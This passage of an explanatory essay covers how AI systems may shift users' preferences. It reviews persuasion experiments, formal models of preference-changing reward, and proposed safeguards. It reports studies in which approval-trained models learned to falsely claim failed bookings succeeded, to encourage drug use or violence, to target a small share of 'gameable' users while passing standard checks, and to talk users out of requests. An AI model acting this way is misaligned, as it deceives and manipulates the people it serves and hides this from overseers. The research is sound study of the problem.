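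Mummolo and Peterson ran such tests with more than 12,000 people in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, and they also argue that online surveys are robust to the problem. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) objects that people may ignore the hints only because they ignore much of the survey. Inattention can't explain the results from the 2,254 people, who had clearly noticed the hypothesis. But the objection is a reason for caution about AI experiments, where participants have to read and answer messages for several minutes. A chatbot that keeps arguing also puts more pressure on people than a line of text about a hypothesis.

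The 0.13 SD therefore gives a sense of scale for conversations with an AI, but not a firm upper limit. The overt conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes nearly three times as far. Very small shifts are more doubtful. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, strong hints never erased or reversed a real difference, but in large online samples they could create an apparent effect where none existed.

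A demand effect is one kind of compliance, which in social psychology means going along with someone outwardly without accepting their view. Maria might also comply because agreeing with the AI is less tiring than arguing. Internalisation means accepting a view as one's own because it fits what one already believes or cares about. Ruling out compliance does not show which of Maria's beliefs or values changed, since she could internalise either a fact about buses or a concern for clean air.

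### Four ways to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could learn more about Maria's 60 in several ways, each with its own blind spot.

| Test | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again weeks later | A rating still near 60 counts against politeness, because nobody is arguing with her any more | She may only remember her last answer |
| Give her a chance to act | Paying or signing something counts against empty talk | She may have supported the charge already and needed a push |
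| Ask about new cases | Support for a ban on wood stoves, which the AI never mentioned, suggests that she cares more about clean air | She may have learned new facts about smoke |
| Present the other side | A return to 40 after she learns that buses would not speed up suggests that information had moved her | She may agree with whoever spoke last |

According to a World Bank blog post on surveys, the usual precautions against answers that please the researcher include measuring actions and separating the survey from the programme in time and staff. If a shift persists after a delay, that suggests it was sincere, but a shift that fades may have been sincere too.

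The best evidence of a change in values comes from new cases, and so far there is little of it. Participants in Hong Kong who judged an offence less wrong mostly wanted the same punishment for it. The evidence for the deontological chatbot's apparent effect on policy opinions was correlational, and weakening belief in one conspiracy theory did not reliably weaken belief in others.

Exposing people to the other side has produced the clearest result for factual beliefs. After a second conversation corrected an AI's false claims about a conspiracy theory, average belief in the theory fell below its starting level, as one would expect if the claims had persuaded people by misinforming them. The moral and political experiments did not include a comparable step.

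### Signing, donating and clicking

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most thorough test of whether AI persuasion extends to action. Participants spent about seven minutes discussing one of eight real petitions with an AI, on subjects such as the voting system, the treatment of pigs and child poverty. The AI had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A signature counted only if the participant opened the petition's page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The table shows the effects compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

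| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Giving part of their own bonus to the organisation | +8 pence | Not measured |
| Directing charity money to the organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Clicking a button up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

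The clicking result depended partly on the child poverty petition and was not statistically significant without it. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 SD and support for the organisation by 0.18 SD.

In the second experiment, as in the first, the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (a correlation of 0.18). With so few versions of the AI to compare, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The correlations also compare versions of the AI rather than individual people, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

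Participants' reports of what they learned are better evidence that the two effects have different causes. Versions that participants said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but reported learning had almost no relation to signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the second experiment, facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, less than helping people plan when and how to act (21.2) or leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6). An AI free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

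An exploratory analysis suggests that this is because the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but raised signing mainly among people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. If Maria already supported the driving charge, an AI could get her to sign a petition for it without changing her preference.

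An action is therefore a different kind of evidence from an attitude rating. It can show that an AI's influence goes beyond words, but not that the person now wants something different. Compliance could also explain some of these actions. Participants signed minutes after the conversation, as part of a paid study, and someone who has just made several small commitments may find it awkward to refuse the next one. A request from a different organisation a month later would be a better test.

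### Preferences made while answering

The idea that people may have no settled preference until someone asks is much older than chatbots. As Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), he and a fellow psychologist, Sarah Lichtenstein, ran an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. People chose between two bets, using chips worth 25 cents:

- The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
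- The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

On average, both bets win the same amount:

safer bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips

long shot: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

About half of the participants chose the safer bet, and about half chose the long shot. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Indifference can't explain this, because people who saw the bets as equal should have priced the safer one higher about as often as the long shot.

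Such a pattern can cost money. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. They would buy the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and sell that for 8, losing 4 chips without playing either bet.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding that people's preferences between bets could reverse. They tested 13 possible flaws, including that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals remained. Later research traced most of them to the way people set prices. People pay more attention to how much they could win when they price a bet, and to their chance of winning when they choose between bets.

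Answers about public policy can reverse in the same way. In an experiment on road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives.

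If two fair ways of asking a question get opposite answers, neither answer is obviously the true preference. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, and compares this view to that of a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Lichtenstein and Slovic later edited a book on this research, also called *The Construction of Preference*.

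Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. That describes many of the questions in the AI experiments, such as whether to support universal basic income or push a stranger off a bridge. If people construct an answer from whatever comes to mind, much of what comes to mind after a recent conversation with an AI will be from that conversation, and its influence should shrink as they remember other considerations. Shifts in political views do fade, but fading alone can't show that people had no preference before talking to the AI. The shifts would also fade if people had held a settled view, learned some facts and then forgotten them.

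### Defending answers they had not given

People can argue for the opposite of an opinion they have just expressed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the questionnaire. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of the statements next to the original ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should. The researchers then asked participants to explain two of the reversed answers.

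Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. This failure to notice a swapped choice is called choice blindness. Fifty-three percent of participants argued for a reversed position at least once, so clearly that three independent raters all agreed they were doing so. Participants noticed more reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed 31% of reversals to ratings at the ends of the scale.

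The same group repeated the trick in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on issues such as taxes and nuclear power until 92% of the altered group had a profile that favoured the side they opposed. These people corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and all of them accepted the profile as theirs. Their voting intentions then moved 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 in a group with unaltered answers.

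The researchers conclude that 48% of voters were open to changing sides, when polls suggested at most 10%. The 48% figure is generous because it includes people who were undecided at the start. About 29% started on a definite side and moved to the other side or became undecided. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

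*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 372 people in total, on whether such shifts last. A tablet moved some of the participants' answers to the opposite side of a 100-point scale. Half of the participants only confirmed the answers on the screen, and the others also gave reasons for them. The table shows how far attitudes moved towards the altered answers that participants did not correct.

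| What participants did | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the answer | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Confirmed it and gave reasons | About 30 points | About 20 points |

These figures probably overstate the effect, because people were more likely to accept alterations to opinions they weren't confident in. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones is fairer. By that comparison, the shift after a week was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Giving reasons had no statistically significant effect when Strandberg and colleagues counted all altered answers. People who gave reasons also corrected more alterations (about 55% versus 45%), so the ones they accepted may have been mostly to weakly held opinions.

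A demand effect is unlikely here, since participants didn't know that anyone had tried to change their answers. They may still have wanted to stay consistent with what they believed they had said. Changes in preference also don't always last. Strandberg and colleagues note that in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, an experiment with photographs of faces, the change was gone after a week.

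These experiments deceived people about their own past answers, which most AI persuasion does not do. The closest AI parallel is a writing assistant that leaves users with a text that states an opinion and looks like their own. The experiments also help explain why so many people thought ChatGPT's advice had not affected them, since someone who misremembers their earlier view can't tell that it has changed.

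### Whether there is anything to distort

If people partly form their preferences while answering, there may be no fully formed preference for an AI to distort. Maria's 40 came from answering a survey question and her 60 came from a conversation with the AI, so it is not obvious why the 40 should count as her preference and the 60 as the AI's.

One could say that Maria had no real attitude, or that the survey failed to capture it. Hall and colleagues consider both explanations in their moral study and find neither attractive. If only opinions that survive a reversal are real, about half of Swedes have no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. And if the survey is at fault, it is hard to explain why people defended the reversed answers so convincingly.

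But the same research suggests that people have some opinion before they are asked. Only 12% to 17% of the answers that Strandberg and colleagues left unaltered had crossed the midpoint a week later, compared with 41% to 47% of the altered answers that participants had accepted. People also corrected alterations to extreme and confident opinions more often, and the Argentine participants' lower confidence suggests that some trace of their first answer remained. An AI can distort a loose leaning as well as a firm conviction, though the amount of distortion is harder to judge when the leaning is loose.

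Even when people start with no leaning, some ways of forming a preference are better than others. Slovic describes a proposal that designers of environmental surveys should work as "architects" who help build preferences, not as "archaeologists" who uncover existing ones. On medical consent, he cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argues that if a doctor's explanation helps to create a patient's preference, the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient.

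Two AIs could each move Maria's answer from 40 to 60. One explains what the charge would mean for drivers, bus passengers and air quality, and asks which matters most to her. The other makes 25 claims in favor of the charge, some of them false, and leaves out everything against it. Neither uncovers a preference she already had. But if Maria later learned how each conversation had worked, she would have good reason to reconsider only the answer she reached with the one-sided AI.

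The Swedish voters are a small example of this. Some had accepted the altered profile but kept their voting intention. When they learned of the trick, they were relieved and disowned the opinions they had just defended. One said, "I'm not a social democrat after all!"

But Maria's later reflection can also depend on how someone presents the facts and in what order. With bets, experience can provide a check. Economists eventually made preference reversals disappear in markets where people chose repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. Maria has no comparable way to check whether she has given clean air the right weight. Standards for good advice can rule out lies, hidden aims and one-sided evidence, but two honest advisers could still leave her with different preferences.

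## Why a target made of preferences is unstable when the AI can change them

An AI whose job is to serve Maria's preferences therefore has some control over what those preferences will be. Carroll and colleagues described this problem mathematically in their 2024 paper, the source of the example about Alice and her diet. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a program that makes a series of choices. At each step the program takes an action, the action earns a reward and affects the state of the world, and one fixed formula sets the rewards. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the rewards depend on a person whom the program's actions can change. It has five parts:

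- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person, and s is the current one.
- Θ is the set of mental states the person could be in, and θ is the current one.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take, and a is the one it chooses.
- T gives the probability of each next s and next θ, given the current s, the current θ and the action a.
- Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, while in mental state θ, would give to action a when it turns state s into state s′.

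θ stands for everything that affects a person's scores, including beliefs and moods. Maria's θ would change if she learned that the driving charge would speed up her bus, or if she came to care more about clean air. The model therefore doesn't separate new information from new values, although Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should generally not count as a change in preferences.

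An AI has an incentive to influence someone if every plan that earns the highest score makes the person's preferences (θ) develop differently from how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

### One plan, two scores

Suppose an AI gives someone either option X or option Y in each of ten periods. The person values X at 6 a period and Y at 4. The AI can instead spend the first period persuading the person to like Y. That period is worth only 2, but afterwards the person values Y at 9 a period.

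| Plan | Scored by the preferences of the moment | Scored by the original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Supply X for ten periods | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 6 = 60 |
| Persuade, then supply Y for nine periods | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 | 2 + 9 × 4 = 38 |

An AI that maximises a person's satisfaction as they feel it at the time will persuade them to change their preferences. They will sincerely prefer the result, even though, judged by their earlier preferences, they have lost more than a third of the value.

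The score of 83 is a sum of numbers from two versions of the same person, which makes sense only if both use the scale in the same way. If persuasion only made the person give higher numbers, so that a new 9 meant the same as an old 6, the plan would be worth 2 + 9 × 6 = 56, and supplying X would be better. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether such scores are comparable at all.

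The result also depends on how far ahead the AI plans. Over two periods, X scores higher than persuasion, 12 to 11, but over three, persuasion scores higher, 20 to 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible sets of preferences and a permanent change between them. Suppose an AI adds up scores that are each based on the person's preferences at the time. If it can earn a higher average score after the change than it ever could without it, it has an incentive to cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

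Planning only a short way ahead does not reliably solve the problem. In another of their examples, clickbait earns a higher score today but leaves readers disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will count the later losses and avoid it.

### Eight ways to score the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for judging an AI's behaviour when preferences can change. The table applies them to the example, on the assumption that without the AI the person would keep getting X and would not change.

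| Criterion | Preferences used for scoring | Best plan in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step | Persuade |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Persuade |
| Initial reward | Those the person held at the start | Supply X |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held at each step without the AI | Supply X |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Supply X |
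| Myopic reward | Those held now, with no planning beyond the current step | Supply X |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to hold, none of which may rate the plan worse than doing nothing | Supply X |

Real-time and final reward both permit unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want more of them if the AI made him a believer. Under final reward, converting him is optimal even for an AI that plans only one step ahead, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Real-time reward resembles the goal of recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time, while final reward resembles RLHF, in which people judge an answer after it has affected them.

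Five of the criteria keep the AI from persuading in this example, but each goes wrong in other cases. Initial reward can trap people in their old views. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, then under this criterion the AI should keep him a believer and convert him again if he starts to doubt. Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

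Natural shifts reward avoids some of this problem because it follows the changes a person would have gone through anyway. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, and it doesn't reward the AI for helping someone improve beyond their natural path. Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether, including much of what a tutor or therapist does, and in most of the paper's examples it allows the AI only to do nothing.

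A myopic AI chooses X in the worked example only because persuasion scores poorly in the first period. If the person valued the persuasive conversation at 7, the AI would persuade them without planning beyond that conversation. Privileged reward requires someone to decide which preferences are correct. If a designer chose the persuaded preferences, the AI would supply Y from the start and score 90, even though the person values Y at 4.

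The researchers' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". It picks a plan that no other permitted plan beats according to every possible self. This protects people from changes that any of their selves would regret, but it also gives each self a veto. For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. ParetoUD forbids the nudge because she doesn't want it now, even though she would be glad of it once she was moving.

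In both Bob's and Diana's stories, the present self scores the influence at −100 and doing nothing at 10, while the later self scores them at 100 and −100. Many people would forbid the AI to convert Bob but allow it to nudge Diana, and no formula that uses only these numbers can do both. The cases must differ in something not included in the numbers, such as whether the AI was honest or whether the person would approve of being changed in that way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express a person's wishes about their own future preferences, and suggest adding them.

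Their examples show that each criterion can fail, but not how often it would in practice. They are cautiously optimistic, because people without a theory of which preferences count still manage to help friends whose preferences change.

### Four targets for an AI assistant

A developer has to base the AI's goal on something measurable, and the AI can influence each possible measure in a different way. The table continues the example of X and Y with four targets defined by preferences.

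| Target | After persuasion | Where the influence enters | What an outside check could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current instructions | The person asks for Y | In the conversation before the instruction | Requests that differ from those of similar people who used another AI |
| Satisfaction ratings | The person rates Y at 9 | In the person's standards and knowledge of the facts | High ratings for work that failed, or ratings that fall when the person learns more |
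| Values stated after talking with the AI | The person says Y matters more | In the statement itself | Answers that differ from those given beforehand or to another interviewer |
| Forecast of what the person would want after reflection | The AI predicts a lasting preference for Y | In the evidence behind the forecast and the choice of what counts as reflection | Forecasts that disagree with one another, or with what people say after reflecting without the AI |

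An AI that follows current instructions can look perfectly obedient even if it influenced them, because a record of requests and responses shows only that the person asked for Y and got it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and seem to have sent its words unchanged. Each reply followed an instruction, but earlier replies had helped to shape the situation that led to that instruction. To detect this influence, an auditor would have to compare people randomly assigned to different AIs. Even then, average requests could look the same if the AI pushed some people towards Y and others away from it.

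Another problem with satisfaction ratings is that people rate what they can see. An auditor can find out that a highly rated booking never went through, but has no similar fact to check when someone is sincerely happy with Y. Waiting for regret doesn't solve this, because Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs during their conversations kept believing them and expressed no regret. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise AI for users' well-being, adds that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into a training signal.

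An assistant that discusses a person's priorities with them before recording those priorities as its goal has helped to choose its own goal. Asking people about their values carries this risk, even though it seems more respectful than counting their ratings. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own aims end up in the wishes it then appears to serve. A second interviewer could reveal that a person's answer depends on who asks, but not which answer is better.

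A forecast of what the person would want on reflection is the only one of the four that could overrule a preference the AI had just produced, but it is also the hardest to check. Carroll and colleagues discuss a well-known version, what people would want "if they knew more, thought faster", and doubt that anyone could reach such a state to confirm the prediction. The AI can't infer people's values from their behaviour alone, because different combinations of values and mistakes can produce the same behaviour, so it has to assume which mistakes people make. It could also make its forecast come true by guiding the person's reflection towards Y.

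### What training on user feedback rewards

An AI's opportunity to influence the preferences that make up its target matters most if training rewards the AI for doing so. Experiments in which researchers tell an AI what to argue for can't show whether training does this. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal even when they did not ask for manipulation and forbade deception.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training models on approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and gave it no instruction to manipulate anyone. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and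 repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks.
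- On political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. A check that averages over all users can therefore miss an AI that harms very few of them.

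The therapy model approved of wishes its users already had, and the booking model lied about a fact, so neither is an example of preference shift. The closest case came when Williams and colleagues used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the booking model's training data. The model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like the AI that persuades a room's occupant to enjoy the cool, it made the request easier to satisfy by changing it.

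The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. Such reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer. Still, training on approval could bias a model's predictions of what someone would want on reflection in the same way.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers simulated the users and set them up to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues describe the advice setting as unrealistic, since its users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful option. They argue that a small minority of real users might well give such feedback, and that this would be enough to produce manipulation. They also expected longer planning to make manipulation worse. Training over as many as ten steps did not clearly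 do so, but it was too unstable to settle the question.

Later work has used feedback from real people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions from its users. Affectionate goodbyes earned these reactions, and the model learned to use them more. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training, and the aggressively trained version began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" This confirms that models learn to exploit real approval, but extra goodbyes hardly change users' preferences.

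Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On artificial prompts, it still sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) replaces a single user reaction with predictions of several user behaviours over different lengths of time, partly to make this kind of exploitation easier to spot.

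There is therefore good evidence that models trained on approval are rewarded for whatever earns it, and that they find some of the shortcuts. None of these studies measured whether a model trained on real users' feedback went on to change those users' preferences.

### What could limit the problem

Persuasion always works in the example of X and Y, but it usually fails in real life. Suppose it succeeds with probability *q*, and the AI goes back to supplying X when it fails. Trying to persuade then scores on average:

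2 + 9 × (9q + 6 × (1 − q)) = 56 + 27q

This is more than 60 only if *q* is above 4/27, or about 15%. In the eight-week experiment on universal basic income, the hidden remarks shifted far fewer hypothetical votes than that, and the open conversation shifted somewhat more. A shift in votes is not the same as *q*, but the comparison suggests that everyday hints would often fall below the threshold, leaving the AI no incentive to persuade, while a conversation devoted to the subject might exceed it.

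This protection disappears if the AI can tell in advance who will give in. It could then persuade only those people, scoring 83 with each, and supply X to everyone else, scoring 60. If 2% of people were persuadable, the average would rise only from 60 to 60.46, but training can find even a gain that small, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where 2% of users were gameable. Evidence that AI has small average effects is therefore only partly reassuring.

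People can also change their minds back. The theorem about long planning assumes a permanent change, but most of the shift in the political experiments faded within weeks. In the example, the person prefers Y to X only while more than 40% of the shift remains, because 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6. In the large UK experiment, about that much remained after a month, so the AI would have to persuade the person again about once a month. If the preference for Y lasted only one period each time, persuasion would never be worthwhile for the AI, since 2 + 9 is less than 6 + 6. If it lasted two, repeated persuasion would still be worthwhile (2 + 9 + 9 = 20, against 18 for X). Fading therefore reduces the AI's gain from influence but doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and a chatbot that people use daily has many chances to persuade them again.

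It also helps that friends can object, a second chatbot can disagree, and people can check facts. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports on models trained to win over simulated audiences, and suggests that real users might reduce the resulting misbehaviour because they know things from outside the conversation and can punish fabrication. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' comments about ChatGPT, describes people who noticed its flattery and then used it only for practical tasks. However, if the people who notice flattery stop discussing personal matters with the AI, its feedback on those matters will come from people who didn't notice.

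### When everyone has a personal assistant

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026) presents a mathematical model that includes some of these competing influences. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in a society whose conditions keep changing. Each person's values change through random exploration, the pull of their neighbours' values, learning from experience, and the influence of the AI. The AI keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards that estimate.

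The estimate lags behind because it averages over the past, so the AI holds its user back. For one person in steadily changing conditions, without neighbours or random exploration, the distance between their values and those that would suit the times settles at:

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here *v* is the speed at which conditions change, *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, *α* is how strongly the AI influences the person, and *λ* is how fast the AI updates its estimate. Without the AI, the lag would be *v*/*w*. With the paper's default values of 0.1 for both *α* and *λ*, the AI doubles that lag. If the AI updated five times as fast, the lag would be 20% longer than without the AI. If it updated ten times more slowly, the lag would be 11 times as long as without the AI.

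Users may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, they rely on the assistant as long as its estimate is close to their own values, even if both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". After a large, sudden change in conditions, a simulated population under strong AI influence stayed poorly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily, while a population under weak influence recovered.

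If institutions follow public opinion, people whose values lag behind can also slow their institutions down, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". By their formula, if institutions respond to opinion as fast as people learn, society changes at half the speed of the outside forces acting on it. Adding assistants with the default settings reduces that fraction from half to a third.

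This failure differs from the one in the example of X and Y because the AI holds people to their old preferences, as Bob's AI does under initial reward, rather than moving them to new ones that are easier to satisfy. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it can also be seen as a type of AI influence. Their finding that a stronger *α* always makes people worse off in changing conditions follows from the assumptions that the AI pulls people towards their past and that the new conditions show where their values ought to go. It is therefore not evidence that an AI should serve people less faithfully. The researchers acknowledge that the second assumption can be false. If society were abandoning human rights, for example, an assistant that held people to their earlier values would be protecting them.

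They also warn that different groups could converge on one average set of values that suits none of them. In the main model, though, people's influence on one another causes this convergence. The AI's pull drops out of the calculation because, in stable conditions, its estimate of the user's values comes to match them.

The model contains no data on whether, or how strongly, real assistants pull people towards their past views. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment pulled people away from their past views, but it had no information about its users from earlier conversations. An assistant that had stored someone's opinions for years might behave differently.

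## Proposed safeguards and what they cost

Safeguards against unwanted influence can also block changes that people would welcome, such as correcting a false belief. Suppose Maria rates her support for a driving charge at 40 because she thinks buses will have to pay it and will raise fares. An AI tells her, truthfully, that buses are exempt, and she moves to 60. A good safeguard would allow this conversation but stop an AI from moving her to 60 with invented facts.

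### Fixing preferences at an earlier date

Developers could record what people want before the AI can influence them, then score all its later actions against that record. This method, called the initial-reward criterion, removed the AI's incentive to persuade in the example of options X and Y.

The same rule works against Maria. Suppose her assistant drafts her letter to the city, and its score depends on her recorded opposition to the charge. If it tells her that buses are exempt, she will ask for a letter of support, which scores badly, so the assistant scores higher by leaving her mistaken. Carroll and colleagues call this problem "reward lock-in".

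Updating the record from time to time lets people learn, but it also gives the AI a reason to influence them before the next update. Suppose developers update the record halfway through the ten periods. The AI can supply X for four periods, persuade the person in the fifth, and supply Y for the rest:

4 × 6 + 2 + 5 × 9 = 71

That is more than the 60 it would earn by supplying X throughout.

Another remedy is to record Maria's aims instead of her opinions. If her recorded aim is cheap and reliable buses, the AI can correct her mistake and still serve that aim. This requires separating what she believes from what she wants. Kanwal and Tran give beliefs a separate variable in their model, but we can't tell from a rating of 40 how much of it comes from a mistake about fares and how much from a love of driving.

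### Learning a goal without steering it

An AI that learns its goal from people while already pursuing it can try to learn whichever goal is easiest to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this. A learning process is "unriggable" if the AI's actions cannot change the goal it will learn on average. It is "uninfluenceable" if facts outside the AI's control determine the goal, so that its actions can only reveal what the goal is.

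In their example, a child can choose which parent to ask, and that parent's answer determines whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1.

| What the parents would say | What the child's choice of parent can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Only reveal the answer | Uninfluenceable |
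| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Change the answer if they disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it | Decide the career | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother because banking pays more. Even if asking her lost the child 1 point whatever the career, it would still ask, giving up the point for an answer it could already predict, because the remaining 9 points (10 − 1) are more than the 1 point available from asking the father. In a simulation where both parents would say doctor, the program avoided asking either of them. Its goal then stayed an even mixture of the two careers, and it got half credit for collecting the banker's money.

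Unriggable learning still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule, so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that its goal is a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

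Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened without the AI. Suppose people tell an AI to pursue whatever goal an envelope contains in an hour. The AI can then put a goal of its own in the envelope. Doing so gains it nothing if they instead tell it to pursue the goal the envelope would have contained had they never switched it on.

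For Maria, this goal would be what she would have wanted if the AI had never spoken to her. That rules out steering, but it makes the AI ignore her corrected opinion unless she would have learned about the exemption elsewhere. Developers could instead choose the goal "what Maria would want if she knew who pays the charge". This would allow the correction and could still be uninfluenceable, as long as the answer doesn't depend on how the AI informs her. But the AI would have to predict that answer, and the prediction would be hard to check.

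Uninfluenceable learning also makes it hard for people to change their instructions. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the AI is running "will almost certainly be riggable", because the AI can influence the people who modify it. So developers would have to decide much in advance, including what counts as asking someone.

### Removing the gain from influence

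Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving certain effects out of the AI's score. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The AI gets credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part:

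score of an action = reward it would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action

In one illustration of a path-specific score, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. With an ordinary program, the robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. With a path-specific score, the program calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route, because the program adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause.

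Fixing preferences at an earlier date is a special case of this method, in which the default is that preferences never change. The default can also be a forecast of how they would have changed. However, experiments alone generally cannot measure the required effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions about people.

Path-specific scoring removes the incentive to influence people, but a system can still influence them without it. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

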